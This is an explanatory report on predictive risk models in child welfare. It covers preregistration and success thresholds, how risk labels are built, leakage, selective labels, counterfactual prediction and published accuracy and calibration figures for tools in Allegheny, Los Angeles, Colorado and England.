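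There is little direct evidence that preregistration improves predictive models. Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use preregistration forms in 90-minute sessions to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. The researchers had to remind several students to commit to one approach before training. When asked what they would do after a disappointing test result, three students said they would keep to the plan, and three described going back to the test data. The study had no comparison group, so it mainly shows where people have trouble following the preregistration process. The case for preregistration rests more on the fact that picking the best of many results tends to overstate how well a model performs.

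Hofman and colleagues expect preregistration to matter less for models in daily use, because new data will eventually show whether a result was exaggerated. In child welfare, this can take a long time. If a model predicts removal within two years, the agency must wait two years to see whether a prediction was right, and by then staff will have acted on thousands of scores.

Preregistration also remains unusual in parts of machine learning. *TypedCSIP* (2026), a paper on classifying conflicts between Chinese laws, describes it as uncommon in language-processing research. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds needs a fixed plan more than an expensive one does, because expense no longer limits how many versions a researcher tries. The same reasoning applies to a developer who can run hundreds of risk models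 cheaply.

### A success bar in four English authorities

What Works for Children's Social Care, an English research organisation, spent 18 months testing machine learning with four local authorities. It set a standard for its models in advance and reported in September 2020 that none had met it. Michael Sanders, its executive director and a co-author of the study, estimated in *We need to talk about machine learning* that about ten authorities were already using such tools to identify risky cases.

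CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021), a digest of the study, reports that practitioners in each authority chose two outcomes to predict, eight in all. Each was whether a case would escalate after a point where a social worker had to decide what to do. One model predicted whether a child whose case the council had closed without action would come back within 12 months and go on to a protection plan or into care. Another predicted whether a child who had finished "early help", a lower level of support, would be referred to statutory services within 12 months. Seven of the outcomes occurred in 2% to 7% of cases, and the eighth in 17%.

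The researchers used three to seven years of records, according to Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*. They tried models with and without text from social workers' reports, and tested models that used only earlier data, as a tool in real use would have to. Adding text improved some models and made others worse. This surprised Sanders, whose earlier research in a single borough had found that text helped considerably.

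Before the analysis, the researchers decided that a model would succeed if its average precision was above 0.65. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each child who had the event, working down the list from the highest score. Suppose three children in 100 have the event, and a model ranks them first, fourth and tenth. The precision at those points is 1 ÷ 1, 2 ÷ 4 and 3 ÷ 10, which averages 0.60, so the model narrowly fails. Its AUC is 0.97, because it correctly orders 282 of the 291 possible pairs of one child who had the event and one who did not.

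A random ranking also scores differently on the two measures, with an AUC of about 0.5 and an average precision roughly equal to the share of children who have the event, here 3%. An AUC of 0.65 is therefore modestly better than chance, while an average precision of 0.65 is very hard to reach for an event this rare.

By CYP Now's count, none of 24 models reached the 0.65 threshold on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, but ten had an AUC above 0.65. If the researchers had chosen the measure after seeing the results, they could have used AUC, kept the same threshold and reported ten successes. They dismissed the AUC results as an "easy win" because the models had mostly recognised the many children who were not at risk.

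Reports of the study differ on the number of models. Community Care describes four models for each of eight outcomes, which would make 32, but it too reports that none succeeded. The reports also differ on the threshold for success, which was 65% precision according to Community Care and 65% accuracy according to *Automating analysis*, a University of Oxford workshop summary. The measure can't have been accuracy, because a model that flagged nobody would have been at least 83% accurate on every outcome. A plan therefore has to name the measure and explain how to calculate it.

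What Works set its performance threshold in advance, but that threshold was not necessarily the right one. Community Care reports that the models missed four in five of the children at risk on average, and that six in ten of their flags were wrong. What Works worried that such a tool could discourage social workers from following up valid concerns. But if four in ten flags were right, for outcomes that mostly occurred in fewer than one case in ten, the models did much better than chance. That might be good enough for offering families voluntary help, though not for removing a child. What Works nevertheless used the same threshold for all eight outcomes.

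If a model misses the standard an agency set for it, the agency may conclude that the standard was too high. It can then set a new one and give its reasons, but it must test the model on children who were not in the earlier test. One model's failure also does not rule out better models. In *Comment*, the president of the Association of Directors of Children's Services (ADCS) pointed out that the study had not asked whether machine learning could ever work in this field.

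The Department for Education now advises councils to set thresholds for precision and recall at the design stage. If tests don't clearly show that a tool is effective, the council may have to redesign it or stop the project. The companion document, *Guidance for developing data analytics tools explainers*, is more lenient and recommends further development when a tool misses its criteria. Without a limit on attempts, or a requirement for fresh data each time, a poor tool could eventually pass by luck.

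### A specification for foster-care extensions

Chor and colleagues describe when to retrain a model but give no rule for abandoning one. The specification below, for a hypothetical state agency, includes such a rule. All its figures are illustrative.

| Item | What the agency commits to |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether a child with an approved plan to return home goes home on the planned date or stays in foster care for up to three more months |
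| Who decides, and when | The caseworker and supervisor make a recommendation 30 days before the planned return. A judge decides. |
| Children covered | Every child in foster care with a planned return in the coming month, about 300 a month |
| Action and capacity | Supervisors review the 20 cases with the highest scores each month. They may recommend more support at home or an extension. A score is never sufficient grounds for an extension. |
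| Event predicted | Confirmed serious maltreatment within 12 months of going home, as a stand-in for serious harm |
| Predictors | Any record the agency held 30 days before the planned return, except parents' health records |
| Costs of errors | A missed case counts as six times as bad as a needless three-month extension. Elected officials have approved this ratio. |
| Test data | All covered children who go home in the 12 months after developers finish the model. Staff see no scores, and an outside evaluator holds the results. |
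| Minimum performance | At least 80 of the 240 flagged children have the event, a precision of one in three |
| Comparison | The tool finds at least 20 more children who have the event than either of two other lists: the 20 cases a month that worry supervisors most, and the 20 with the most earlier removals |
| Fairness | Among children who do not have the event, the share flagged differs by no more than five percentage points between racial groups |
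| People consulted | Parents who have had children in care, young people who have left care, caseworkers, foster carers, judges and parents' lawyers |
| Rule for abandonment | If the tool misses any minimum, staff never see its scores. Developers may revise it once and test it on the next year's children. A second failure ends the project. If the tool passes, the agency runs a field trial, and withdraws the tool if children stay in care longer and serious maltreatment does not fall. |
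| Changes | The agency publishes each change with its date, its reason and the name of the person who approved it. Nobody may lower a minimum after seeing test results. |

The minimum precision is calculated from the relative weights of the two errors, 1 and 6. If an extension prevented all the harm, the break-even probability would be 1 ÷ (1 + 6), or about 14%. The agency cautiously assumes that an extension prevents only half the harm, which raises the figure to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5 × 6), or 25%. Because 240 children is a small sample, the tool must reach a measured precision of one in three. The margin of error at that level is about six percentage points, so the true precision is probably above 25%. The tool still needs a field trial after it passes, because the assumption that extensions prevent half the harm is a guess.

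This test takes two years, because the last children to go home need 12 months of follow-up. If the tool works, some children whom a review might have protected will have gone home to danger during that time. The agency could save time by testing on the most recent year of existing records, if the developers had never used them. But it would lose the comparison with supervisors, because nobody asked supervisors at the time which cases worried them.

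Community Care reports that Hackney council in London dropped its Early Help Profiling System in late 2019 because it had not delivered the expected benefits. A written rule for when to drop a tool makes such decisions easier, since managers agree to it before they have spent money and staked their reputations on the tool. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a similar rule for research that uses language models, in which researchers would state in advance what rate of unusable answers would make them discard a model and move on to the next.

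### Changing the plan

A common objection is that a fixed plan stops people from learning. Developers often understand a problem only after working with the data. Hofman and colleagues observed a student who had planned to fill gaps in the data with the average value. During training, the student decided that the most common value would work better, but kept to the original plan. Circumstances in child welfare may also change during the project. If a legislature narrows the definition of neglect and the agency keeps the old one, its model will not match current law.

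Form B allows for this by having researchers list their changes before they test the model, so that readers can judge whether a change was reasonable. After seeing the test results, researchers may still explore the data freely, but they must label what they find as exploratory and confirm it on new cases.

*Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026), a machine-learning study, registered its plan on 13 August, before training any models. After reading the results, the researcher filed an addendum on 5 October with further experiments, labelled exploratory, and left the original plan and its thresholds unchanged. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), another machine-learning study, stated in advance what it would conclude if a result missed its threshold. Three early results did, and the researchers used each failure to design the next stage. An agency could similarly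 draft, before the test, the announcement it would make if the tool failed.

A plan is also easy to evade. A developer could build the model first and register the plan afterwards, or depart from it without telling anyone. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) used software that would not run an experiment if anyone had altered the committed plan, and logged every departure in a file that allowed additions but no deletions. A child welfare agency could use a simpler safeguard and have an outside evaluator hold the test results until the developers have handed over their predictions. Even an agency that follows its plan may still have chosen an event that is a poor stand-in for harm.

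## How is risk defined in data?

To operationalise a tool, developers turn the agency's records into a table. Each row describes one case at one moment. The label column records whether a chosen event happened afterwards. The other columns hold the predictors, which are facts the agency already knew at that moment. The model only relates the predictors to the label, so "risk" means the risk of the event recorded in the label column.

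### Building the table

For example, in Chor and colleagues' data for the placement-support programme described above, each row is one child living in a foster home on the first day of a month, so a child who spends a year in foster homes can have 12 rows. The label is 1 if the child changes placement at least once in the next six months, and 0 otherwise. For a row dated 1 January 2020, that period ends on 30 June.

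The predictors include the child's treatment history, needs assessments and earlier moves. Developers count the moves separately over the past 1, 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, because a recent run of moves may mean something different from an old one. The output is a monthly list of the 100 children with the highest scores.

Some rows for four invented children might look like this:

| Child | Date of row | Moves in past 6 months | Moves in past 24 months | What happened next | Label |
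|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 January 2020 | 0 | 1 | Moved on 14 July 2020 | 0 |
| A | 1 February 2020 | 0 | 1 | Moved on 14 July 2020 | 1 |
| B | 1 January 2020 | 2 | 5 | Moved on 3 March 2020 | 1 |
| C | 1 January 2020 | 1 | 1 | Went home on 20 February 2020 | ? |
| D | 1 April 2020 | 2 | 6 | No move by 30 September 2020 | 0 |

Developers use the "what happened next" column only to work out the label. Child A's two rows have the same predictors and opposite labels, because the move falls just outside one six-month period and just inside the next. Developers need a rule for Child C, because going home is not a failed placement. They could enter 0 or leave the row out. They also need a rule for a planned move to live with an aunt. If they label that move 1, the tool will pick out children for a programme that exists to prevent such moves.

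A longer follow-up period captures more events but delays the label. On 1 July 2020, the newest rows with complete six-month labels are from 1 January. With a two-year label, such as Allegheny County's, the newest would be two years old.

What each row of data represents also matters. Allegheny's developers used one row for each child on each referral, which gave them 82,211 rows for 46,507 children, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. Screeners act on the highest score in the household, so a family with four children has four chances of a high score. This effect is limited because siblings' scores are usually close together, as Grimon and Mills found in Colorado.

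### Predictors that give away the answer

Leakage happens when a predictor contains information that nobody would have had on the row's date. Chor and colleagues warn against using the date a child later entered care to predict the result of an earlier investigation, and against using assessment fields that staff overwrite.

Suppose the agency's database has a field for "current placement type", and a worker updates it when child B moves from a foster family to a group home on 3 March. Developers who download the data a year later will find "group home" in B's row for 1 January, when B was still with the foster family. Because every row is supposed to describe a child in a foster home, any other entry reveals that the child later moved. A model that uses this field to predict moves would look almost perfect on old records. In live use, the field would be worthless as a predictor because it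 would contain "foster home" for every child on the list. To prevent this, developers can rebuild each row from dated entries, or the agency can save a copy of its records every month.

Leakage can also come from the way developers divide the data. The developers of the first Allegheny tool kept each child out of both the training and test data at once, but allowed siblings to be split between the two. Siblings share much of their family history and often, presumably, the same outcome, so the model was partly tested on families it had already been fitted to. The county later acknowledged that the AUC it had reported, 0.77 to 0.78, was too high. For the second version, the developers kept all the children on a referral together and reported an AUC of 0.76. That version also used different predictors, so the difference between the AUCs doesn't show how much leakage inflated the first.

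A predictor must also keep the same meaning between training and use. Allegheny dropped public benefit records and most of its mental health and addiction fields from the second version of its tool because the source systems had changed how they recorded this information.

Some predictors are caseworkers' opinions. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) compared caseworkers' notes on about 2,000 cases in Washington State with the ratings the same workers had entered on a standard risk form. In 31.5% of cases where the notes described an unsafe home, the form recorded no risk on that item. The rating most strongly linked to overall risk was the parent's "cooperation with agency", which partly measures how well the parent and the caseworker got on. The notes may also be wrong, but developers who use only the form would not see the disagreement.

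### What the usual labels count

No agency records whether a child was truly in danger, so every label in use misses some children who were in danger and includes some who were not. Erin Dalton, then a deputy director of Allegheny's human services department, told the Associated Press (2017) that there was no perfect thing to predict, and that the researchers had built the best model they could for repeat referral and removal.

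| Label | Danger it can miss | What else it can count |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat referral | Children whom nobody reports again | Custody disputes, and repeated calls about one issue |
| Substantiation | Maltreatment that nobody investigated or could prove | Changes in the legal definition |
| Serious injury or death | Neglect and emotional abuse that leave no injury | Accidents, if the definition ignores the cause |
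| Removal | Children whom the agency never visited, or protected at home | Differences between investigators and courts |

Allegheny stopped using repeat referral as a label for several reasons. Screeners found that calls that scored high on it often did not seem to warrant investigation. When the developers compared scores with hospital records of injuries, the repeat-referral scores added no information beyond the removal scores. Referral is also the stage at which Black children are most over-represented, so a model that predicts future referrals gives them higher scores.

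In *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment*, Vaithianathan, Rouland and Putnam-Hornstein used substantiated maltreatment as the label in a model for children born in New Zealand in 2010. This label is a problem because it puts unsubstantiated cases in the same class as safe children. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity*, a study of a model built on health insurance records, cites earlier research in which unsubstantiated reports strongly predicted later confirmed maltreatment, fatal injuries and emergency visits.

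Serious injury or death is the outcome closest to what agencies want to prevent, but it is rare. Dividing Doyle's figure of 1,400 deaths a year by the 7.7 million children in recent allegations gives about one in 5,500, a crude estimate because the figures come from different years. At that rate, Allegheny's 46,507 children would include fewer than 20 deaths over two years, far too few to train a model with hundreds of predictors. Adding serious injuries helps if the agency can separate abuse from accidents. Illinois used a private company's model to predict serious injury or death within two years. According to Chor and colleagues, it classed too many children as high-risk while missing some who went on to suffer severe harm, and the state dropped it. The company kept its method secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the failure was due to the label.

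Removal is far more common than death, but using it to measure risk leaves out families whom the agency could help without taking the child. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, give the example of a parent with a history of drug abuse, where a visit may be worthwhile even if removal is unlikely. If screeners came to favour cases that end in removal, they would neglect children for whom milder help would work, and families would have more reason to see the agency as an opponent.

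### Past practice becomes future data

Before a court removes a child, someone has to report the family and a screener has to send an investigator. The chance of a removal following from a first report is therefore a product:

P(removal) = P(report) × P(investigation, given a report) × P(removal, given an investigation)

The danger a child faces affects all three terms, but so do the habits of neighbours, screeners, investigators and judges. Doyle's Illinois study showed that some investigators removed children more readily than others, so for children near the borderline the label partly depends on which investigator was next on the list. The developers of the Allegheny tool accept as valid the concern that such models predict the system's response instead of the underlying risk.

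Chor and colleagues give the example of a neighbourhood that police watch closely, which may produce more hotline calls and investigations than another with just as much abuse. Once an agency acts on scores built from such records, the difference can grow. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 reported children, 100 of them in danger. The agency investigates 600 children in the first and 400 in the second. One investigation in ten finds danger and leads to removal, so the records show 60 removals and 40. Developers who divide removals by reported children get a risk of 6% in the first neighbourhood and 4% in the second, although the true figure is 10% in both. If the agency then shifts 200 investigations to the first neighbourhood, next year's records will show 80 removals and 20, or 8% and 2%.

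Allegheny's developers avoided this error by training the second version only on the 45,801 rows in which the agency had investigated. In the example, 10% of investigated children are removed in both neighbourhoods, however the agency divides its visits. The agency's choice of whom to investigate can still affect scores through the predictors, because an investigation that finds nothing stays on the family's record and can raise its next score. Grimon and Mills report that most of the Colorado tool's predictive power comes from the household's past involvement with the agency.

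Training only on investigated children also leaves developers with no examples of the others.

### Children whose outcome nobody saw

This gap is called the selective labels problem, and decisions to extend foster care show it clearly. For an agency that wants to know which children can safely go home, the natural label is "returned to care within 12 months", which can be observed only for children who went home.

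Suppose 1,000 children have a plan to go home, and the agency sends 700 home and keeps 300 in care for longer. Of the 700, 70 (10%) return to care within a year. Nobody knows what would have happened to the other 300. If all 1,000 had gone home, the share returning within a year could have been anywhere from 7%, if none of the 300 returned, to 37%, if all of them did. The records are consistent with any rate in that range.

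Staff did not choose the 300 at random. A caseworker may have smelled alcohol on a father's breath at a visit and never written it down. Among children with identical records, those the agency kept would then be in more danger than those it sent home, so a model trained on the 700 would score the kept children too low. Some of the 300 go home a few months later and get a label, but by then the family has had more time and more help.

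The usual correction gives extra weight to children who resemble those missing from the data. If staff sent home one in four children with a certain history, each child sent home counts four times. This assumes that the child sent home was like the other three in every relevant way that the records omit. The correction also fails if staff never send such children home, because there is then nobody to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that this is common when experts decide, since experts treat the clearest cases alike.

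They proposed using that agreement as information. In Allegheny's hotline records, when a child's details implied less than a 5% chance of investigation, they labelled the child "safe", following the screeners' judgement. This made little difference because screeners were seldom so sure about screening a child out. In partly simulated data with many such decisions, the ordinary model did badly on these children, and testing it only on investigated children did not reveal the problem.

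In the 2021 paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues extended the method to children whom screeners consistently investigate even though removal seldom follows. They first checked that the pattern came from many screeners, not just one or two. The removal label failed to capture the risk in some of these cases, and the new method made predictions for them more precise. The method rests on the assumption that experts who agree are right, which cannot be tested with the data. If staff always kept children in care when a parent had been in prison, the method would label all those children unsafe to send home, though the agency had never sent any of them home.

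### Predicting what happens under a stated action

A child may have a good outcome because the agency stepped in. In the placement-support programme, children who received support and then did not move get a label of 0, just like children who never needed it. Chor and colleagues want to know how many of the 100 children on the list would have moved without support, but ordinary labels don't show this.

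Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, deal with this by naming the action in the prediction. For a hotline, they estimate the chance of a new referral if the agency does not investigate. An invented example shows why this matters:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 100 | 100 |
| Investigated in the past | 80 | 20 |
| Chance of a new referral if investigated | 10% | 5% |
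| Chance of a new referral if not investigated | 40% | 20% |
| New referrals on record | 8 + 8 = 16 | 1 + 16 = 17 |

A model trained on all the records would estimate a slightly lower risk for the first group than for the second, at 16% against 17%. Without an investigation, however, the first group's risk is twice as high as the second's. Training the model only on children the agency did not investigate corrects the estimates to 40% and 20%.

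This relies on three assumptions. Investigating one family must not change what happens to another. Every kind of child in the data must have had some chance of not being investigated. And the records must contain everything that influenced both the screener's decision and the child's outcome. The third assumption is the hardest to believe and impossible to test, although Coston and colleagues' data included the screeners' ratings of risk and danger.

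Testing such a model is awkward, because nobody knows how the investigated children would have fared without a visit. Coston and colleagues fill the gap with an estimate for each child. Let s be the predicted chance of a new referral without an investigation, q the chance that the agency would leave a child with that record uninvestigated, and Y what happened (1 for a new referral, 0 for none):

if the agency investigated: estimate = s

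if it did not: estimate = s + (Y − s) ÷ q

The second line corrects the prediction by its actual error, giving more weight to the kinds of children the agency seldom left alone. The result for a single child can be an impossible value, such as one above 1, but the average over many children is accurate if either the predictions s or the chances q are right.

Coston and colleagues applied this method to more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny hotline, with a new referral within six months as the label. They then tested how well the scores identified children whom the agency later placed in foster care. If screeners investigated the highest-scoring half of calls, the ordinary model would identify just over half of these children, about as many as choosing calls at random. The model that estimated risk if a call were not investigated would identify 73%. This result supports the method but does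 not show how much the county's live tool would gain from it, because neither model was that tool and the comparison treats the agency's own placements as proof of danger.

Removal could not be the label, because the agency doesn't remove children it hasn't investigated. The remaining option was repeat referral, which the county had dropped for good reasons. A hospital admission for injury can happen with or without an investigation, so it may be a better label for this kind of model.

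For foster-care extensions, the stated action is going home, so the training data are the same 700 rows as before, for the children who went home. Renaming the prediction doesn't add what no one recorded, such as the smell of alcohol, so the agency would have to get caseworkers to write down why they kept a child. The prediction also goes out of date quickly, since a child who was unsafe to send home in March may be safe in June. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2023) studied caseworkers' notes and found that risks and protections shift throughout a case, so an estimate from a single date gives an incomplete picture.

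### Models of leaving care

Wisconsin's re-entry model is fully subject to the selective labels problem, since only children who have left the system can re-enter it. Models of how children leave care are less affected.

Ahn, Gil and Putnam-Hornstein (2021), in *Predicting youth at high risk of aging out of foster care*, predicted which young people who had entered care between the ages of 12 and 14 would leave without a permanent family by 18. Their best models, using California records from 1991 to 2018, reached a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.49. The outcome is usually on record whatever the agency decides, because it is defined by the young person's age. However, for a child who enters at 12, the label may not be known for six years, and it reflects how hard the agency looked for families in that time. Staff could also change the outcome by acting on a high score, making the prediction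 come true if they stopped looking for a family or making it look wrong if they looked harder.

The Hilton Foundation's *Aging out of Foster Care in Los Angeles* (2024) describes a model that predicts whether people aged 18 to 21 will use an emergency shelter or street outreach service within three years. The 10% with the highest scores used these services at nearly four times the rate of the others. The label counts only service use, so it misses a young person who sleeps in a car and never meets an outreach worker. The foundation also found that everyone ageing out of care appears to be at elevated risk, so a low score is not evidence that a young person has secure housing.

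### Does removal track harm?

Grimon and Mills defend removal as "one of the more relatively firm indicators of severe concern" that agencies hold. A removal has a definite date and normally needs an investigator's recommendation and a judge's approval, whereas a malicious caller can create a referral in minutes. The weakness of removal as a measure is that the agency helps to produce it, so developers have checked the scores against hospital records, which the agency does not write.

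In Allegheny, researchers linked referrals to records from the children's hospital that most local children use. The table gives odds ratios for hospital visits after a referral, comparing children under the high-risk protocol with all others. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Cancer serves as a control, because a score that measures danger at home should not predict it.

| Reason for visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
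|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The score tracks harm that doctors recorded, but the county went too far in concluding that the tool identifies only children at risk of abuse-related injuries. The score's link to injuries from abuse is weaker than its link to injuries in general. Among children who are not Black, the ratio for cancer is as high as the one for abuse, and its 95% range, 1.16 to 2.43, excludes 1. That could be due to chance, but the score may also reflect something broader, such as poor health or frequent hospital use.

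The Colorado evidence is cleaner in one respect, because Grimon and Mills looked at children whose scores the workers never saw, so the scores could not have influenced who got help. Children with higher scores had more hospital visits of the kinds doctors associate with maltreatment. Children whom the agency removed during the trial also scored 0.46 of a standard deviation higher on an index of such visits than children it did not remove. Some of that gap may arise because children in care see doctors more often, though this should affect emergency admissions less.

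These checks support using the score to rank children, but they don't show how likely a child is to be harmed. In Colorado, the top score of 20 corresponds to a 48% chance of removal, but no one has worked out the chance of abuse at that score.

Hospital records are also an imperfect measure of maltreatment. *Risk of Maltreatment-Related Injury* (Lee, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and Gilbert, 2012) examined 260,294 admissions of children under five in England for fractures or injuries to the head or neck. Hospitals had coded only 3.2% as related to maltreatment. Doctors miss some abuse, but most injuries are probably accidents, so a score that predicts injuries in general may be predicting hazards such as crowded homes and busy roads rather than maltreatment. Much maltreatment also never shows up as an injury. In *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants*, 70% of the children had no injury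 on record before a doctor diagnosed maltreatment. Most of the referrals that Allegheny's screeners score concern neglect, for which injury records are the weakest check.

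## How accurate are the tools on new cases?

A score can correlate with hospital visits across thousands of children and still be wrong about most of the children it flags. To learn how often it is wrong, an agency has to score cases that were not used to build the model and check what happened to those children. The result depends a good deal on which cases the agency chooses and which measure it reports.

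### Testing on later years

The simplest way to get a test set is to split old referrals at random into training and test cases. This shows how accurate the model is for new children, but not how accurate it will be in later years. In live use, a model is always applied to referrals that came after its training data, when laws, staff and databases may have changed. A random split puts referrals from before and after such changes in both sets, so the test can't detect whether the changes make the model less accurate.

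A time-ordered test imitates live use. Suppose an agency wants to predict removal within two years, and its developers imagine that today is 1 January 2021. The newest referrals with a complete two-year outcome came in at the end of 2018, so the developers can train on nothing later. They then test the model on referrals from 2021, whose outcomes are complete by the end of 2023. Referrals from 2019 and 2020 go unused, because their labels depend partly on removals that had not yet happened on the imagined date. The developers can repeat the exercise for several years:

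| Train on referrals from | Training outcomes complete by | Test on referrals from | Test outcomes complete by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2016 | End of 2018 | 2019 | End of 2021 |
| 2015 to 2017 | End of 2019 | 2020 | End of 2022 |
| 2016 to 2018 | End of 2020 | 2021 | End of 2023 |

If precision is similar in every row, the agency has some reason to expect similar precision next year. The 2020 row is a useful test of whether precision holds when conditions change, because reports dropped when schools closed during the pandemic.

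Developers in Allegheny and Los Angeles took their test cases from the same years as their training cases. For version 2 of the AFST, which came into use in late 2018, the Allegheny developers used referrals from April 2010 to July 2014, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, August 2022) describes a model built on referrals from 2016 and 2017. Its developers chose those years so that the two-year follow-up would end before the first lockdowns. This kept the lockdowns from affecting the outcome labels, but the model went live in August 2021, when its newest training case was more than three and a half years old. In Allegheny the gap was more than four years. Both tools may be less accurate in use than in their tests, which can't measure the difference.

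### The top of the list

AUC gives equal weight to every pair of children, including pairs far down the list, where the order makes no difference because the agency won't act on either child. Suppose 10 of 1,000 referred children will suffer serious harm, and two models each have an AUC of 0.75. The first model ranks five of the ten at the top and the other five halfway down. The second ranks all ten about a quarter of the way down. An agency with 100 places in a support programme would reach five of the ten children with the first model and none with the second.

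As the example of 1,000 referrals showed, precision falls as an event becomes rarer, even if the AUC stays the same. The Los Angeles model has an AUC of 0.83, and the county planned to flag the 10% of investigations with the highest scores for extra supervision. In the test data, 56.9% of the flagged children entered foster care within two years, compared with 13.8% of all children. Those flagged children made up 40.8% of all the children who entered care. The table shows what the model's precision would be for rarer events if its false-positive and false-negative rates stayed the same.

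| Share of children who have the event | AUC | Precision among flagged children |
|---|---|---|
| 13.8% (removals in Los Angeles) | 0.83 | 57% |
| 1% | 0.83 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.83 | 0.8% |

The model flags about 5% of the children who don't experience the event. These false positives are fewer than the true positives when 13.8% of children experience the event, but outnumber them by about 120 to one when only 0.1% do.

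A more useful measure is therefore precision among the children an agency can serve, as Chor and colleagues suggest, especially when compared with the precision of picking names at random. In Los Angeles, the flagged group had about four times the average rate of removal. *Identifying Early Help Referrals for Local Authorities with Machine Learning* (Lima Neto, Bailiss and colleagues, 2023) tested a model that picks out young people for early help for Leicestershire County Council in England. Its recall was 83% and its precision was 38%. Staff had chosen early help for 33% of everyone in the data, so random picks would have been nearly as precise. These figures imply that the model flagged about 72% of the young people it scored. The developers had lowered the threshold to raise recall. At the standard threshold of 50%, the same type of model found only 16% of those who needed help, with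 a precision of about 50%.

### Does 20% mean 20%?

A model is well calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. To check this, developers might take 500 children in the test data with a predicted risk of about 20%. If the model is well calibrated, about 100 of them should have the event, though chance variation would usually put the number anywhere between 82 and 118. If only 60 do, the rate is 12% and the model overstates the risk for children like these. Developers repeat the check at every level of risk, because a model may be accurate for medium risks but far off for high ones.

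A model can rank children well but still be poorly calibrated. Halving every predicted probability from a well-calibrated model leaves the order of the children and the AUC unchanged, but makes every probability too low. Conversely, a model that gives every child the average risk is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell higher-risk children from lower-risk ones.

Calibration matters because the break-even thresholds discussed earlier are probabilities. If an investigation is worthwhile above a 9% chance of serious harm, a worker can't tell from an AFST score of 17 out of 20 whether a child is above that threshold, because each step on the scale holds 5% of the cases in the developers' data. The tools in Colorado also display a percentage, but it is the chance of removal rather than serious harm.

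A model can also lose its calibration when an agency moves it to another place. In *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*, Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019) set the cut-offs for the tool's 20 scores using the whole Denver area, and checked removal rates at each score in test data from that area. Families in Douglas, a wealthy suburb of Denver, have lower removal rates on average. Good calibration for greater Denver is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the removal rate at each score is right for Douglas.

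### What a top score means

The main published figures all concern removal within two years. The dates in the first column are when the reports appeared, which was sometimes long after the model was built.

| Tool and date of report | Referrals used to build it | AUC | Group | Removed within two years | Share of all removals found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFST version 2 (April 2019) | 2010 to 2014 | 0.76 | High-risk protocol, 23.8% of referrals | 47.6% | 53.7% |
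| AFST version 2 (April 2019) | 2010 to 2014 | 0.76 | Score of 20 | About 55% | Not given |
| Los Angeles (August 2022) | 2016 to 2017 | 0.83 | Highest 10% of investigations | 56.9% | 40.8% |
| Colorado trial county (February 2026) | 2010 to 2014 | 0.76 | Score of 20 | 48% (predicted) | Not given |
| Douglas County (January 2026) | 2015 to 2016 | Not given | Score of 20 | 35% | Not given |

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the Douglas percentage. It also reports that children scoring below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal. The Colorado figures come from Grimon and Mills. They also give the AFST an AUC of 0.72, lower than the one in the table, citing an internal county report from 2019. The county's public report from the same year gives 0.76. The internal figure may refer to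 another version of the tool or to live cases, but Grimon and Mills don't explain it. The public report's results table gives the high-risk protocol a precision of 47.6% and a recall of 53.7%, but its text gives about 43% and 55%.

Of every 100 children with the top score, about 45 in Allegheny, 52 in Colorado and 65 in Douglas County would not enter foster care within two years. These children are false positives for removal, but some of them may have been unsafe at home, and some of the top-scoring children who did enter care may not have needed to leave home.

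The 48% displayed in Colorado is a prediction, and the trial there was too short to check it. Staff removed 2% of all the children in the trial, but the trial lasted only 17 months, so no child was followed for two full years. If removals are less common now than in 2010 to 2014, the 48% is too high.

The percentages also don't describe every reported family. Allegheny's test covered only investigated referrals, and the Douglas model predicts whether a child would be removed if the agency investigated. In Los Angeles, about a third of the removals resulted from the investigation already under way. Predicting those removals improves the tool's figures but gives supervisors little chance to prevent them.

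Low scores can also be wrong. In the test data for the AFST's earlier low-risk rule, about one in 13 (7.6%) of the referrals the software would have recommended screening out ended with a child in foster care within two years.

Even children with top scores have a fairly small risk of the most serious harm. In their Denver data, Vaithianathan and colleagues found that 957 of 221,519 referrals preceded, by at least 60 days, an incident recorded as severe, near-fatal or fatal. Scores of 19 and 20 together cover a tenth of referrals, or about 22,000. Even if all 957 had been in that group, fewer than 5% of its members would have gone on to such an incident. About 27% of the incidents actually involved a child who had earlier scored 19 or 20. The ranking is still informative, since a random tenth would include about 10%. In Allegheny, each extra point on the 20-point scale was associated with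 about 0.07 more deaths or near-deaths per 1,000 children, or roughly 1.4 more per 1,000 at the highest score than at the lowest.

### Against a simple rule and against staff

A precision of 48% means little unless the agency knows how well it could do without the model. Allegheny's developers compared four statistical methods on the same 451 predictors. Ordinary logistic regression had an AUC of 0.64. LASSO, which kept 126 of the predictors, and two more complicated methods that combine hundreds of decision trees each had an AUC of 0.76. The county reasonably chose LASSO because it is easier to run and check for faults than the tree-based methods.

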